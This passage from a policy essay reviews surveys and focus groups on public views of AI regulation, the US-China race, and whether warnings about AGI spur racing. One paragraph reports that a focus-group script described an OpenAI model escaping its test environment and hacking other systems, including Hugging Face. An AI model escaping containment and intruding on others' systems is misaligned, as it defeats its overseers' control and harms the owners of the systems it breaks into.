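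People can worry about China and still want international oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults from the spring of 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Asked whom they would trust most to run very capable AI systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", but more than half of the remaining choices went to a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. People who worried more about China were more likely to choose the American government or private firms, but worry about China made no clear difference to support for a multinational partnership.

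People readily agree with warnings about losing control of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 84% thought the risk was serious and wanted Congress to address it. The institute favours regulation, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true level of concern is probably lower. Across eight questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for compulsory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions described different policies in different words, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording. Republicans were keener than Democrats on measures presented as security, such as export controls, which 72% of Republicans supported.

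People find it easier to agree with a warning than to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about the danger to human existence ranked last in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children ranked first. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to picture a disaster that has never happened.

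An actual incident may make such warnings more convincing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August. In the first, the researchers cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second, they described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real to both groups. The researchers had also changed other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled experiment. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

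Some conservative men in these groups worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China. This worry is usually an argument for racing, but it led most of them to support a binding international agreement.

Support for international agreements is weaker in China and the United States, the countries that would have to make them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. Proposals that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than those that put innovation first, but in China the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% of American voters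 supported international coordination, but the question was about coordinating with allies.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a direct test of whether talk of conflict is self-fulfilling. Forty-two people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of American and Chinese cooperation on AI over the next century. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers wanted to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Their estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others', although 38% of them had authorised the attack. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small, and the estimates measured whether people expected cooperation, not whether they supported it. When a researcher tried a similar scenario on about 40 Americans from outside the forum, it made no significant difference to their views on cooperation,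 but 90% of the conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of the liberals.

### From the public to officials

None of these studies tested how wording affects the people who decide whether a country races. An official who works on China hears about the rivalry every day, so one more message about it is likely to matter less to them than to a voter who has barely thought about the subject. Officials also have secret briefings, lobbyists and their careers to consider.

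Some studies offer clues about how officials might differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. Officials come mostly from that group. The closest evidence is probably from the RAND exercises by Predd, Chessen and Smith, in which belief in a first-mover advantage was associated with more aggressive advice, but the exercises did not test different wordings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, but local officials do not make policy towards China.

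Public opinion can still limit what officials do. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that it has less influence on subjects voters consider unimportant, and in 2025 people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. By June 2026, 74% of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll expected AI to become a more important political issue. If they are right, politicians may find it harder to cite China as a reason to have no rules.

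### Whether to speak at all

Beall thought many people in Washington did not know or did not believe that AGI might come soon, and he blamed this partly on the AI risk movement's own caution. He said many people, including some in his audience, had until recently considered it dangerous to talk to the government about AGI. They saw the subject as an "info hazard", meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. His account is somewhat exaggerated, since Buchanan and his colleagues had brought ideas about AI scaling into the White House in 2021.

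The case against such warnings is that listeners remember the prize and forget the danger. The congressional commission recommended a race without mentioning control, whether or not it took the idea from Aschenbrenner. Hegseth acknowledged the danger of "imperfect alignment" but chose speed anyway. The full warning could prevent a race in the invented example, but it may not be enough in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of disaster above 10% if the alternative was falling behind.

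Defenders of speaking openly say that the claim about AI's power is true, or at least likely. When the movement was accused of bringing the commission's recommendation on itself, one forum user asked what would have gone better if nobody had said anything. The user suspected that silence achieved little, because AI's power becomes obvious as it arrives. Claude Mythos supports this view, since its skill at breaking into software alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve without the need for an essay about superintelligence.

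Companies also had their own reasons to talk about AGI. In 2017, Altman described a Chinese AGI project to intelligence officials when he wanted funding. If AI risk thinkers had kept quiet, officials would have heard about AGI mainly from people selling it, and would probably have heard less about the risk of losing control. Silence could have worked only if nearly everyone had kept quiet, and someone trying to raise billions of dollars was unlikely to do so.

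This is a good defence of saying that AI will be very powerful, but not of everything people have said in the name of candour. It is disputed whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, and there was little public evidence that China was racing to build it when Helberg and others said it was. A candid adviser would have to tell officials both of these things too.

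A separate argument defends hawkish language as a tactic. Around the end of 2024, a forum user who disliked the race story expected many effective altruists to reply that both parties had already turned against China and that the movement was too weak to change their minds. Campaigning for cooperation would only marginalize it, so it should talk about holding China back and win what safety measures it could. Samm Sacks's comments to Transformer about the power of the word "China" in Washington support this view, and Beall devoted much of his speech to outcompeting China before he called for a treaty.

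Werner gave the main answer in 2024, that setting "us" against "them" does win government support but also gives China a reason to race. Another forum user made a similar complaint about export controls, but went too far in calling them a declaration of hostility and the worst possible policy for preventing an arms race, since controls might also allow time to reach an agreement. Still, Abiri argues that talk of a race weakens rules at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. If so, people who use such talk to be heard are damaging the policies they hope to discuss.

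Invoking China may not even be necessary to win support for safety rules. Voters support them without hearing about China, and the administration accepted a limited form of oversight in 2026 mainly because it was worried about hackers. The forum user's imagined realists also assumed that Trump's movement would have no interest in working with other countries on AI. Trump's agreement with Xi on an incident channel is some evidence against that, though he still opposed global rules.
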